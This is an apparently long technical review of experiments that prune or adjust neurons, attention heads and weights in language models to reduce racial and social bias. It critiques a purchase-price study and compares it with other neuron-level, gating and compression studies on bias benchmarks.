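|---|---|---|
| Services | Medical services, personal cheffing, tax preparation | Hourly rate in dollars |
| Activities | Skiing, bird watching, pottery | Hours per week |
| Finance | Stock investments, private school tuition, childcare | Percentage of income to save each month |

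None of these is a legal task, so the experiment can't show whether pruning would change a charging memo or a sentence.

### Three ways to choose the neurons

The scoring rule produces a separate set of neurons for each request. Ma and colleagues combined these sets in three ways, and each time measured the remaining bias on the ten purchase requests:

- In the prompt-specific test, they pruned the neurons they had found on a request and tested the model on that same request. For the bicycle, they used the bicycle's own set.
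- In the within-context test, they used only neurons that appeared in the sets for all nine other purchase requests. For the bicycle, a neuron had to appear in the sets for the chair, the car, the oven and so on.
- In the cross-context test, they used only neurons that appeared in the sets for all nine requests about services, activities and finance.

If $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set for purchase request *i*, and $\mathcal{D}^{\text{new}}_j$ is the set for request *j* from the other subjects, the within-context set for request *k* and the cross-context set are

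$$\mathcal{D}_k^{\text{within}} = \bigcap_{i \neq k} \mathcal{D}_i, \qquad \mathcal{D}^{\text{cross}} = \bigcap_{j=1}^{9} \mathcal{D}^{\text{new}}_j$$

They did the same with attention heads. The prompt-specific test is the easiest because it uses the same request and names to find the neurons and to check whether pruning them reduces the bias. Ma and colleagues describe it as a best case that may overfit, meaning the chosen neurons could reflect quirks of one request that don't apply to others.

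### How much the gap shrank

The table shows the mean SMD across the ten purchase requests. A negative value means lower offers for Black-associated names, and the percentages show how much closer to zero the mean moved.

| Test | SMD after pruning neurons | Reduction | SMD after pruning heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | – | −0.59 | – |
| Prompt-specific | +0.07 | 88% | −0.17 | 71% |
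| Within-context | −0.20 | 66% | −0.31 | 47% |
| Cross-context | −0.37 | 37% | −0.57 | 3% |

In the prompt-specific test, pruning neurons slightly overshot, so Black-associated names received marginally higher offers.

With no pruning, a randomly chosen offer from the white-associated group is higher than one from the Black-associated group 66% of the time. Equal treatment would make this 50%. Within-context neuron pruning lowers it to 56%, and cross-context neuron pruning lowers it to 60%. These estimates assume that the offers follow a bell curve.

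Pruning neurons worked better than pruning heads in every test, perhaps because removing a whole head is a cruder change.

Much of the effect disappeared before the subject changed. The mean SMD for neurons fell by 0.44, from +0.07 in the prompt-specific test to −0.37 in the cross-context test. About 60% of that drop (0.27) occurred between the prompt-specific and within-context tests. Both tests concern purchases, so this part of the drop is hard to describe as a failure to transfer between domains. For a bicycle, for example, the change was from its own neurons to those shared by a chair, a car and seven other products.

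According to the paper's introduction, a fix based on financial decisions reduced bias by about 40% when applied to commercial transactions. The experiment in the methods section, however, pooled finance with services and activities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of finance. Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable* also lists hiring decisions among the scenarios, but none of the prompts listed in the paper are about hiring.

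### What the inlier ratio can miss

A pruned model could stop showing racial bias just because it no longer gives sensible prices. To check for this, Ma and colleagues calculated the inlier ratio, the share of answers that contain a usable number within the range of the original model's answers. The ratio was at least 0.98 for every request and every kind of pruning, and almost exactly 1 in the cross-context test.

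This rules out obvious failures, such as giving no number or offering several million dollars for a car. But suppose the original model's offers for a bicycle range from $50 to $500, and the pruned model offers $60 every time. Its inlier ratio would be 1 and its racial gap zero, but its advice would be useless to a buyer. The standard could be looser still, because the appendix describes the range as covering all prompt variations. If the researchers used one range for all ten products, an offer of $10,000 for a chair would pass because it is normal for a car.

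The ratio also doesn't measure the model's other abilities. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested these after setting neurons to zero in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model above, a bias score based on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.47 to 0.07, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions in four languages also fell, from 53.5% to 43.2%. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but the bias score also fell much less, by 26%.

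*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) reports that permanently zeroing biased neurons in a conversational model made its answers shorter, less specific and off-topic, even when the input was neutral. Counting inliers could miss this loss of quality, because a short answer such as "$150" would still count as an inlier.

These results don't mean that the pruned Llama-3 model lost knowledge. In *Fairness Pruning*, small Llama models kept 99.5% of their scores on general tests, on average, after the researchers zeroed 5 to 20 neurons. But each prompt-specific set in the purchase experiment contains at least 5% of the neurons that Ma and colleagues ranked, a far larger edit. Testing the model's general knowledge before and after pruning would show how much it lost, if any.

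### Fewer neurons in the broader tests

The tests differ in both the number of neurons they switch off and the subject of the requests used to find those neurons. A neuron stays in a within-context or cross-context set only if it appears in all nine original sets, so adding a request can shrink the set but cannot enlarge it.

The set of neurons can shrink sharply. Suppose each request identifies 1,000 neurons, and each comparison with another request keeps 70% of those remaining. After nine requests, 1,000 × 0.7⁸, or about 58, are left. If each comparison keeps 90%, about 430 are left, and if it keeps 50%, only about four. Requests about skiing, tax preparation and childcare have less in common than requests about ten household goods, so the cross-context set is probably the smallest. Ma and colleagues say they altered the model least in this test. They monitored set sizes when choosing their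 thresholds, but don't publish them.

Pruning fewer neurons could reduce the bias less even if none of the bias were specific to one context. For example, if the same 1,000 neurons caused the racial gap in every task and each contributed equally, but the cross-context method found only 370 of them, pruning those would reduce the gap by 37%. A researcher who saw only that the reduction fell from 88% to 37% might conclude that most of the bias was specific to purchases, even though none of it was.

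The unpublished set sizes could even support the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Suppose a typical prompt-specific set has 5,000 neurons and the cross-context set has 500. These sizes are invented, but the published results don't rule them out. Pruning moved the SMD by 0.66 in the prompt-specific test and 0.22 in the cross-context test, which would be about 0.13 and 0.44 per thousand neurons. Each shared neuron would then have, on average, more than three times the effect, and it would be reasonable to conclude that the neurons common to many contexts matter most.

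The problem is more obvious for attention heads. Each request identifies between 35 and 40 heads. If 70% remained after each comparison, only two or three would be left after nine requests. Pruning so few might do almost nothing even if the bias is general, so the 3% reduction is weak evidence that the bias is context-specific.

The effect of pruning doesn't always grow steadily with the number of neurons. *Fairness Pruning* tested this with religious bias in Llama-3.2-1B, taking neurons from the top of a single ranking. On the same set of questions, all with too little information to answer, the bias score was 5.33% before pruning. It fell to 3.67% when the researchers zeroed five neurons but rose to 6.67% when they zeroed 40. It is therefore risky to correct for the size of an edit with a simple calculation, such as dividing the effect by the number of neurons.

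Researchers could separate the effect of set size from the effect of context by pruning random subsets of each prompt-specific set, matched in size to the cross-context set. If these subsets also reduced bias by about 37%, the size of the edit would explain the weaker result. A much larger reduction would favour the context-specific explanation.

A simpler approach would be to prune the full set of neurons from one request, such as tax preparation, rather than an intersection of sets, and test the model on another request, such as bicycles. Researchers could repeat this for every pair of the 19 requests. Each edit would remove a prompt-specific set chosen by the same rule, so the edits should be more similar in size, and researchers could adjust for any remaining difference. Ma and colleagues had already computed all 19 sets, but they don't report this test.

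They also appear to have used the same thresholds throughout. Thresholds that work well for one request may be too strict when a neuron has to pass them nine times. Loosening them, or requiring a neuron to appear in at least six of the nine sets, would leave a larger cross-context set and might reduce bias more.

### Random neurons as a control

The purchase experiment also lacks a random control, which a size-matched test wouldn't replace. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control in *I CAN Debias* on several models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They looked for neurons that help a model avoid stereotyped answers, so switching these off should make it more biased. For comparison, they switched off random neurons with the same distribution across layers and across the query, key and value matrices.

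The study's questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so the unbiased response was to point that out. Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially did this 66.6% of the time. Switching off random neurons lowered the figure to 59.9%, while switching off the selected neurons lowered it to 2.3%. Switching off random neurons had more effect on questions about age, where unbiased answers fell from 47.0% to 33.7%. The study covered age, disability, gender, physical appearance, nationality and sexual orientation, but not race.

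So random changes can noticeably affect a measure of bias in this model, though much less than well-chosen ones. Here they mostly made the bias worse, which gives no particular reason to think they would have narrowed the gap in bicycle prices.

Several other experiments also found that random neurons did little:

- *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias, found no statistically significant effect from switching them off.
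- *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* found only marginal gains in fairness.
- Lin and colleagues made 50 random selections for each type of stereotype and found that the neurons chosen by their score reduced bias more.

This makes it less likely that the purchase results are entirely a side effect of disrupting the model. However, some of these edits were much smaller. The largest effect in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, for example, came from pruning 25 neurons. Randomly pruning 5% or more of a model could be far more disruptive.

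Another problem is that zero may be an abnormal value for a neuron. *GKnow* warns that setting activations to zero can put a model in a state that never occurred during training. If a neuron usually has an activation of around 3 for both Black-associated and white-associated names, pruning it removes that constant contribution along with any difference between the two groups. Replacing the activation with its average would preserve the constant part, but it can also create combinations of activations that never occurred during training.

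### The overlap needs a chance baseline

Ma and colleagues support their conclusion with a second kind of evidence. For each request about services, activities or finance, they calculated the share of its neurons that also appeared in the set for each purchase request:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathcal{D}^{\text{new}} \cap \mathcal{D}^{\text{purchase}}|}{|\mathcal{D}^{\text{new}}|}$$

The results ranged from about 12% to 16%. Purchase requests shared more neurons with one another, and the researchers take the lower overlap between subjects as a sign that much of the bias depends on context.

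Whether an overlap of 12% to 16% is low depends on the size of the sets. If a purchase set contains 5% of all neurons, a randomly chosen set will share about 5% of its neurons with it. The observed overlap would then be about two and a half to three times the chance level, which is evidence of sharing. But if a purchase set contains 14% of all neurons, the observed overlap would be about what chance predicts. The thresholds guarantee only that each set contains at least 5% of all neurons.

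The baseline also depends on where the neurons are. Expected overlap by chance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \sum_{\ell} q_\ell\, r_\ell$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of the other-context set that lies in part ℓ of the model, and $r_\ell$ is the fraction of that part's neurons in the purchase set. Suppose a purchase set contains 5% of the model's neurons, but all of them are in one half of the model. They make up 10% of that half. If the other set lies entirely in the same half, chance overlap is 10% rather than 5%.

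The pruned neurons in Llama-3 were more common in the feed-forward blocks, and slightly more common in the middle and later layers. Studies using other methods found a much stronger concentration in the last layers. Gamboa and colleagues found most of their bias neurons in the last two layers of Llama-3.1, and in *Fairness Pruning* the final layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and type of bias. These studies used different scores and prompts, so where bias neurons appear may depend partly on how researchers look for them.

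*Fairness Pruning* raises the same concern about its own overlaps, noting that sets drawn mostly from one layer will share neurons by construction. Each set there had about 131 neurons, and the layer had 5,440. Two random sets of that size would share about three neurons, whereas the measured overlaps correspond to between 67 and 93. Chance therefore explains very little of that result, but it can't be ruled out for the purchase experiment without the set sizes.

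Fixing the number of neurons in advance makes overlaps easier to interpret. Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 for each type of bias. In Llama-3.1, pairs of types, such as gender and nationality bias, shared between 11% and 77% of their neurons. Chance would give about 0.1% if the neurons were drawn from all the feed-forward blocks, and under 2% even if they all came from the last two layers. The same neurons clearly recur, but they might be handling the fill-in-the-blank format the prompts shared. The study also compared types of bias rather than contexts, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons are involved in racial bias for prices and for medical fees.

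Even an overlap well above chance wouldn't prove that bias is shared in the purchase experiment. A neuron that the rule selects only because it ranks between the cutoffs could rank similarly on every request, and so appear in many of the sets even if it has nothing to do with race.

### What changed besides the subject

The requests also differ in the unit of the answer. The three services requests call for a price in dollars, as the purchases requests do, and their neurons had the highest overlap with those for purchases. Neurons for the activities requests, which call for hours, overlapped less, at about 12% to 13%. The model may use similar neurons whenever it estimates a price, whatever the subject. Asking for the price of a pottery lesson instead of the hours to spend on pottery would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the unit.

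The meaning of bias is also less clear in some of the new contexts. A lower offer hurts a seller, but being told to spend fewer hours bird watching or to save a smaller share of income isn't obviously a disadvantage. The selection rule ignores the direction of the gap, so some neurons selected in the other contexts could have raised the answers for Black-associated names there. There is no particular reason to expect that removing those neurons would raise the offers for a bicycle.

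The names, by contrast, including the surnames Washington and Becker, stayed the same in every test. Some of the 37% reduction that carried over could come from neurons that respond to these surnames rather than to race. The experiment doesn't show whether any of the fixes would work for a name with a different surname, such as Jamal Robinson, which a deployer would need to know before using one.

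Pooling the three other subjects hides differences between them. A neuron that affected finance and purchases but not pottery would not be in the cross-context set. The neurons behind the 37% figure are therefore those that passed in all nine requests, and a fix based on services alone might have worked better.

The test also covered transfer in only one direction, from the other subjects to purchases. A fix developed on purchases might work better or worse on finance. *I CAN Debias* studied a different kind of transfer, between types of bias, and found it highly asymmetric. Switching off the neurons found for one type sometimes harmed another type more than the original. That asymmetry is a reason to test transfer between subjects in both directions too.

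### Robustness checks and replication

Ma and colleagues capped extreme prices in their main analysis (winsorizing) so that a few answers would not dominate the averages. Without the caps, the pattern was similar but less pronounced, as expected, since extreme prices increase the standard deviation and so pull every SMD towards zero.

Their check with the Wasserstein distance helps rule out that pruning only made prices more scattered. That distance is never smaller than the gap between two groups' average prices, so a model with more scattered prices but the same dollar gap could not score close to zero. But the check doesn't address the size of the edit, because they switched off the same neurons in each analysis.

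According to the paper, the results depend on the pruning methods and measures used, and the loss of effectiveness in new contexts may vary with the model and the dataset. The paper covers only racial bias in advice about people with Black-associated or white-associated names. Its method compares two groups at a time, so it would need changes to handle more.

The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Newer models often show smaller gaps between names, or gaps in the other direction, so they may have less of this bias to remove. Ma and colleagues published the work in June 2025 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the three tests since then, either on a newer model or with sets of equal size.

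## Do other neuron-level experiments agree?

Other experiments support Ma and colleagues' finding that changing selected neurons can change a model's measured bias. The size of the effect varies between experiments, and in some of them pruning made the bias worse. Most also measure whether a model gives stereotyped answers to benchmark questions, whereas Ma and colleagues measured whether a racial cue changes its advice about a person.

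This research began with smaller models. Gamboa and colleagues trace it to a 2020 study in which Vig and colleagues estimated how much individual neurons and attention heads contributed to gender bias. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used gradients to find bias neurons in models like BERT, which fill in blanks rather than write text. The same year, Yang and colleagues removed bias neurons from models that follow instructions. *Fairness Pruning* cites an experiment on BERT models in which each stereotyped association depended on one to three neurons, and zeroing those neurons consistently made the model less confident in the stereotype.

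Results from newer models are more mixed. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) focused on race and looked for the neurons that represent it in three open models. The table compares their experiment with four others.

| Study | Models | What it measured | Units changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong guesses about a patient's race | Up to 20 neurons per group, reversed | Most common error fell or disappeared |
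| *Fairness Pruning* | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Salamandra-2B | Stereotyped answers | 1 to 40 neurons | Bias rose or fell |
| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B, Olmo-3-7B | Stereotyped answers in four languages | 500 neurons | Bias fell by 22% to 85% |
| *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* | GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B | Stereotyped sentences | About 400 neurons | Almost none |
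| *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* | Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B | Answers judged to be biased | Selected neurons, adjusted during the conversation | Racial bias fell by 37% to 57% |

None of these experiments used a legal task, and none measured a price, a salary or a sentence.

### What a stereotype score measures

Three of the five studies use BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One of its questions describes a straight man and a gay man at a doctor's office and asks which of them is sick because of AIDS. Nothing in the description settles this, so the correct answer is "unknown". For questions like these, the standard bias score simplifies to

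$$s = \frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $n_{\text{stereotyped}}$ is the number of answers that follow the stereotype, and $n_{\text{opposite}}$ is the number that go against it.

A damaged model can do well on this score. Suppose a model answers 600 questions and gives 300 correct answers, 200 stereotyped ones and 100 opposite ones. Its score is (200 − 100)/600, or about 0.17. If pruning damages the model so badly that it chooses at random, it will give about 200 answers of each kind. Its score will fall to about zero, even though it now gives about 400 unsupported answers instead of 300.

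This may explain part of the largest reduction in the table, the 85% fall in bias that Gamboa and colleagues measured in Llama, because the same edit damaged that model's general knowledge. Gemma and Olmo lost less accuracy and kept more of their bias. Gemma's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points and its bias by 22%.

The researchers also calculated each model's score from the 150 stereotypes on which it was most biased. Scores chosen for being high will tend to fall after almost any disturbance to the model. The researchers didn't test random neurons, but they did compare two ways of choosing neurons. One method looked for neurons that were active on one kind of biased sentence and quiet on others, including neutral sentences from Wikipedia. In Llama, it picked about 750 neurons for each type of bias, and zeroing them reduced the score by only 20%. The gradient method achieved the 85%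 reduction, so it was finding neurons that mattered more than most. The study covered nationality but not race.

### Neurons that name a race

Hu and colleagues worked with toxic statements about minority groups and with sentences from clinical notes. They trained a simple classifier to predict the group from the residual stream at the end of the model. This gave them a direction $w$ for each group. They then compared it with the fixed vector $v_i$ that each neuron adds to the stream:

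$$\text{score}_i = \frac{w \cdot v_i}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the neuron pushes exactly in the group's direction, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The researchers took the 20 highest-scoring neurons from the last four layers and kept those that clearly promoted words about the group.

The neurons differ between models and relate to several aspects of race. One neuron in Llama promotes "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz", and another promotes Chinese surnames. One in Qwen promotes "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation". All three models have neurons that link Native Americans to words such as "colonial".

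To test whether these neurons affect answers, the researchers asked the models to infer a patient's race from indirect clues, such as language or country of origin. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral's most common error was labelling white patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

The researchers then reversed the neurons for the wrong label instead of zeroing them. They multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that each neuron always made its usual words much less likely. When they used neurons found from explicit mentions of race, the original error disappeared in all three models. Qwen gave the right answer for every patient it had misclassified in this way, Llama for about 80% and Mistral for 75%. Reversing neurons found from indirect clues left some of the errors in place. Raising the factor to 20 damaged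 the output, and 63% of Qwen's answers named none of the three groups.

Reversing a neuron that promotes the word "Asian" makes that word less likely, so it isn't surprising that the models stopped giving the label. The results also cover only patients the models had misclassified, so they don't show whether the edited models could still correctly identify Asian patients. The percentages for Qwen and Mistral are based on very few cases.

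The experiment also didn't test diagnosis or treatment, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't directly measure unequal treatment. A model could identify every patient's race correctly and still recommend worse care for one group. Hu and colleagues conclude that changing a small set of neurons can't fully control biased behaviour.

### Edits that increase bias

*Fairness Pruning* gives the clearest examples of pruning that backfired. The researchers ran eight experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, each time zeroing neurons that reacted to religion, age or race. They measured bias separately on questions with too little information to answer and on questions with enough, and no edit reduced both scores. Zeroing the five neurons that reacted most to race raised the first score from 1.70% to 1.97% and the second from 1.75% to 2.05%, averaged over the whole benchmark. On the race questions with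 too little information, the unedited model already leaned slightly against the stereotype, so pruning had no stereotyped bias to remove.

Many of these changes are small. On the 600 BBQ religion questions that give too little information to answer, zeroing five neurons cut the surplus of stereotyped answers from 32 to 22. Five answers switching from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped would be enough to do that. The effect was larger in Llama-3.2-3B, where zeroing 20 religion neurons cut the surplus from 36 to 9. But on questions with enough information, the same edit overshot zero, moving the bias score from 3.84% to −1.67%.

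The same edit can also improve a model's response to one prompt and worsen its response to another. Given a sentence about a police officer approaching a Black man at night, the original Llama-3.2-1B continued with "I'm going to shoot you." After the researchers zeroed the five race neurons, it wrote "I'm going to have to search you." But when the prompt was about a Latino family moving to a new neighbourhood, the edit introduced neighbours who "started to hate them". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the range of effects, so the examples can't show whether improvement or harm is more common.

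Alex D'Souza's University of California, Davis, thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, also found that many single-neuron edits to GPT-2 Small made stereotyped sentences more likely. D'Souza looked for neurons that were more active on stereotyped sentences than on others, then zeroed the top 100 of each of three types, one at a time. On average, the edits made the stereotyped sentence less likely by 0.03% or less, and between 41% and 51% of them made it more likely.

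D'Souza's method of choosing neurons may be part of the problem. D'Souza scored each neuron by dividing its activation on the stereotyped sentence by its activation on the alternatives, and some ratios exceeded 700,000. A ratio that large usually means that the denominator was almost zero, not that the neuron was unusually important for stereotypes.

A second method used a classifier that distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using the model's attention heads. Removing about 5% of the neurons from its input lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza zeroed about 400 such neurons inside the models, Llama-3.2-1B preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.7% of the time, down from 58.2%, and GPT-2 Small changed even less.

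D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. Many neurons can push the residual stream in the same direction, so removing some of them removes only part of the signal. The starting vectors for the words also carry some of it. A classifier could identify the racial stereotype in 78% of cases from those vectors alone, before any layer had processed the text.

One way to avoid harmful edits is to check whether each component favours biased or unbiased answers. *BiasGym* (2025) does this for attention heads and zeroes heads that favour biased answers. The researchers first train the bias into the model so that they know exactly what to look for. However, a bias added this way may not use the same heads as one the model learned from ordinary text.

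### Where the neurons and heads are

Most of the studies found bias neurons near the end of the model. In *Fairness Pruning*, the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B contained 54% to 80% of the 200 highest-scoring neurons, depending on the category, compared with about 6% if they were spread evenly over its 16 layers. The final layer's share was 37.5% to 69% in the larger Llama and 79% to 94% in Salamandra-2B, a model trained heavily in Spanish.

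This pattern depends on how the signal is measured. When the researchers measured it earlier in the same feed-forward blocks, it often peaked in the middle layers. Their score also tends to be higher in layers with generally large activations. Hu and colleagues looked only at the last four layers, so their results can't show whether earlier layers matter.

Some experiments found bias neurons outside the late layers. Gamboa and colleagues found many of Llama's neurons for disability bias in its early layers. In GPT-2 Small, D'Souza's highest-scoring neurons were spread over all 12 layers. Even where late neurons matter, they may only carry out the last step in producing a biased answer.

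Researchers also disagree about which part of a layer to search. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang and colleagues searched the attention layers, citing evidence that these encode social bias while feed-forward blocks store facts. Gamboa and colleagues and *Fairness Pruning* searched only the feed-forward blocks. All three groups found neurons that affected bias, so none of these studies can establish that bias is mainly in one part.

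Studies of whole attention heads often find bias in the later layers as well. Gamboa and colleagues cite work that found gender-biased heads in the last four layers of GPT-2, and the heads most biased on gender and race in the last layer of BERT. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) compares fair and unfair responses to identify the heads that contribute to the unfair ones, then masks those heads while the model runs. Masking leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a deployer could turn it off.

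A head that responds to gendered pronouns may also help the model keep track of who "she" is, so Jahan removes only part of the head's output instead of masking all of it:

$$x' = x - V^{\top}V x$$

Here $x$ is the output of the head and $V$ contains four directions associated with the bias. The subtraction removes the part of the output along those directions.

### Overlap between groups, languages and tasks

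The neurons for different kinds of bias overlap considerably. *Fairness Pruning* measures this with the Jaccard index $J$, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The researchers compared the top 1% of neurons for age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. In the two Llama models, the index for each pair of categories was between 0.204 and 0.324. For sets of equal size, the share of neurons in common is

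$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

which gives 34% to 49%. The researchers conclude that 66% to 88% of each category's neurons belong to that category alone, but this doesn't follow. If every category shares at least 34% of its neurons with any other, no more than 66% can be unique to it.

Changing the language reduced the overlap further. In the Llama models, only about 23% to 33% of the top neurons for a category were the same in English and Spanish. Gamboa and colleagues found a similar overlap, 7% to 31%, between pairs of languages drawn from English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They suggest that models represent bias more similarly in languages with plenty of training data, because the overlap was highest for English and Chinese and generally low for pairs involving Filipino. But their Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the other languages had all seven types of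 bias, which could account for some of the low overlap.

There is less evidence about different tasks. In all three models, some of the neurons that Hu and colleagues found using toxic statements appeared again when they used clinical notes. These include a neuron in Qwen that promotes the word "black". A model may therefore reuse neurons to represent race in different settings, but that doesn't mean it reuses them to make biased decisions.

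Gamboa and colleagues tested, in a limited way, whether a fix found with one type of test works on another. They identified neurons using fill-in-the-blank sentences, then pruned them and measured bias on multiple-choice questions. Pruning still reduced bias, but both benchmarks test social stereotypes. None of the five studies identified neurons in one kind of decision, such as setting a price, and tested them on another, such as recommending a criminal sentence.

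### Effects on other groups and abilities

Pruning for one group can change how a model answers questions about another. *Fairness Pruning* tested Salamandra-2B in Spanish, where its religion score before pruning was −9.72%, meaning that it already leaned against the stereotypes. Zeroing five neurons associated with age moved the religion score to −14.81%, while zeroing 20 moved it to −7.87%.

The small Llama models kept nearly all of their general ability after the edits that were tested, but the researchers didn't test it after the edit that changed bias the most, which zeroed 20 religion neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the good results come from edits that barely changed the bias, so they don't show that a large reduction would be equally harmless.

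### Adjusting neurons during a conversation

A neuron that contributes to bias in one conversation may be useful in another. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* therefore proposes turning neurons down temporarily instead of removing them. The method has four steps:

1. Another language model, mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo, scores the conversation for bias.
2. A gradient method finds the neurons that contributed most, looking separately at the current turn and at earlier ones.
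3. A set of contrasting questions tests whether the biased idea has persisted through the conversation.
4. As the model writes its next answer, the method multiplies the activations of the selected neurons by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate.

The gate is

$$g_t = \sigma(S_t + 0.8\,C_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the bias score, $C_t$ measures how much of the bias has persisted, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. As printed, this formula does the opposite of what the researchers describe. With both scores at zero, the gate is 0.5, and with both at 1 it is 0.86, so the neurons would be most active when the conversation was most biased. Reversing the sign would fix the direction, but the gate would still cut the neurons' activity in half when there was no bias at all. The program the researchers ran may differ from the formula.

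The table shows the percentage of answers judged racially biased on BBQ and on F²-Bench, which also includes longer conversations. "Steering" means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations.

| Method | Mistral, BBQ | DeepSeek, BBQ | Mistral, F²-Bench | DeepSeek, F²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 39.2 | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| Changing the prompt | 38.7 | 35.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Filtering the output | 32.1 | 21.7 | 38.3 | 39.4 |
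| Steering | 19.8 | 25.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 |
| Permanent pruning | 35.6 | 31.9 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Adjustable gate | 28.7 | 19.7 | 22.0 | 19.8 |

The adjustable gate reduced racial bias in every column, but steering did better for Mistral on BBQ, and permanent pruning did about as well for DeepSeek on F²-Bench.

The main advantage of gating over permanent pruning was better answers. On scales from 0 to 1, the gated model scored 0.93 for knowledge and 0.90 for coherence, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 after permanent pruning. These comparisons depend heavily on automated judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the main judge of the final answers and also produced the bias score that controlled the gate, so the method may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo rates well. Human annotators checked 20% of the answers and agreed with one another fairly well.

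### Compression can change bias by accident

Developers also prune models to make them faster and cheaper to run, not to change their bias. This pruning usually removes individual weights, the fixed numbers that connect neurons, rather than whole neurons. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects stereotyped answers in nine models.

The researchers used BBQ and a similar benchmark called UnQover. The table shows how often two of the models correctly answered that the information was missing, before and after removing a quarter of the weights. The methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove.

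| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, UnQover | Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | Qwen-2.5-7B, UnQover | Qwen-2.5-7B, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 30.1% | 76.4% | 73.2% | 86.3% |
| Smallest weights | 17.9% | 69.1% | 51.4% | 85.5% |
| Wanda | 42.0% | 68.2% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| SparseGPT | 35.6% | 67.1% | 70.6% | 85.4% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | 60.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 86.6% |

Ordinary compression often made the models more likely to guess, but not always. Llama pruned with Wanda did better than the original model on UnQover but worse on BBQ, so whether pruning seemed to help depended on the benchmark.

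Debias-SparseGPT is the researchers' own method. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. It chooses the pruned weights $\hat{W}$ to keep the following quantity small:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WX_0 - \hat{W}X_0 \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WX_1 - \hat{W}X_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert W\Delta X - \hat{W}\Delta X \rVert^2$$

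$W$ is the original set of weights, $X_0$ and $X_1$ are a layer's inputs for the two sentences, and $\Delta X$ is the difference between them. The first two terms keep the layer's output close to the original for each sentence. The third term preserves the difference between the two outputs, so that pruning doesn't widen it.

This objective protects a model from new bias but isn't designed to remove the bias it already had. Llama's UnQover result nevertheless doubled, from 30.1% to 60.5%. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence was already low on many of these questions, so a modest change to its weights could alter many answers.

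The choice of weights to remove mattered as much as the number. When SparseGPT could remove any half of Qwen's weights, the model's UnQover result rose to 78.4%. When it had to remove exactly two weights from every group of four, which is also half, the result fell to 28.5%, worse than random guessing. Adding 256 ordinary dialogues to the text that guided the pruning raised it to 42.5%. A bias score can therefore rise or fall by tens of points even when nobody has chosen the weights for their connection to bias, so a fall in bias after a large edit is weak evidence that the edit removed the source of the bias.

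## Do edits to directions and learned features carry over better than edits to neurons?

Sometimes they do, but the evidence conflicts. In one hiring study, an edit derived from short invented scenarios still removed most of the racial gap on real résumés. In another, an edit that had worked well broke the model when the researchers reworded the prompt and presented the applications as bulleted lists. Neither team pruned neurons on the same tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 37% reduction that carried over in the purchase experiment.

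### Directions in the residual stream

Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in the residual stream. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers in a token's vector. The further the vector lies along a race direction, the more strongly it signals one race over another. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, so hundreds of neurons can each shift a token's vector slightly along the race direction without any of them specialising in race.

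Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. After reading an application, the model's vector is (7, 1) if the name is Black-associated and (10, 5) if it is white-associated. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the race direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose one neuron adds the 3 and another adds the 4. Pruning the first neuron changes the second vector to (7, 5), which reduces the length of the difference from 5 to 4.

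Projection removes everything that lies along the direction, whichever neurons put it there:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

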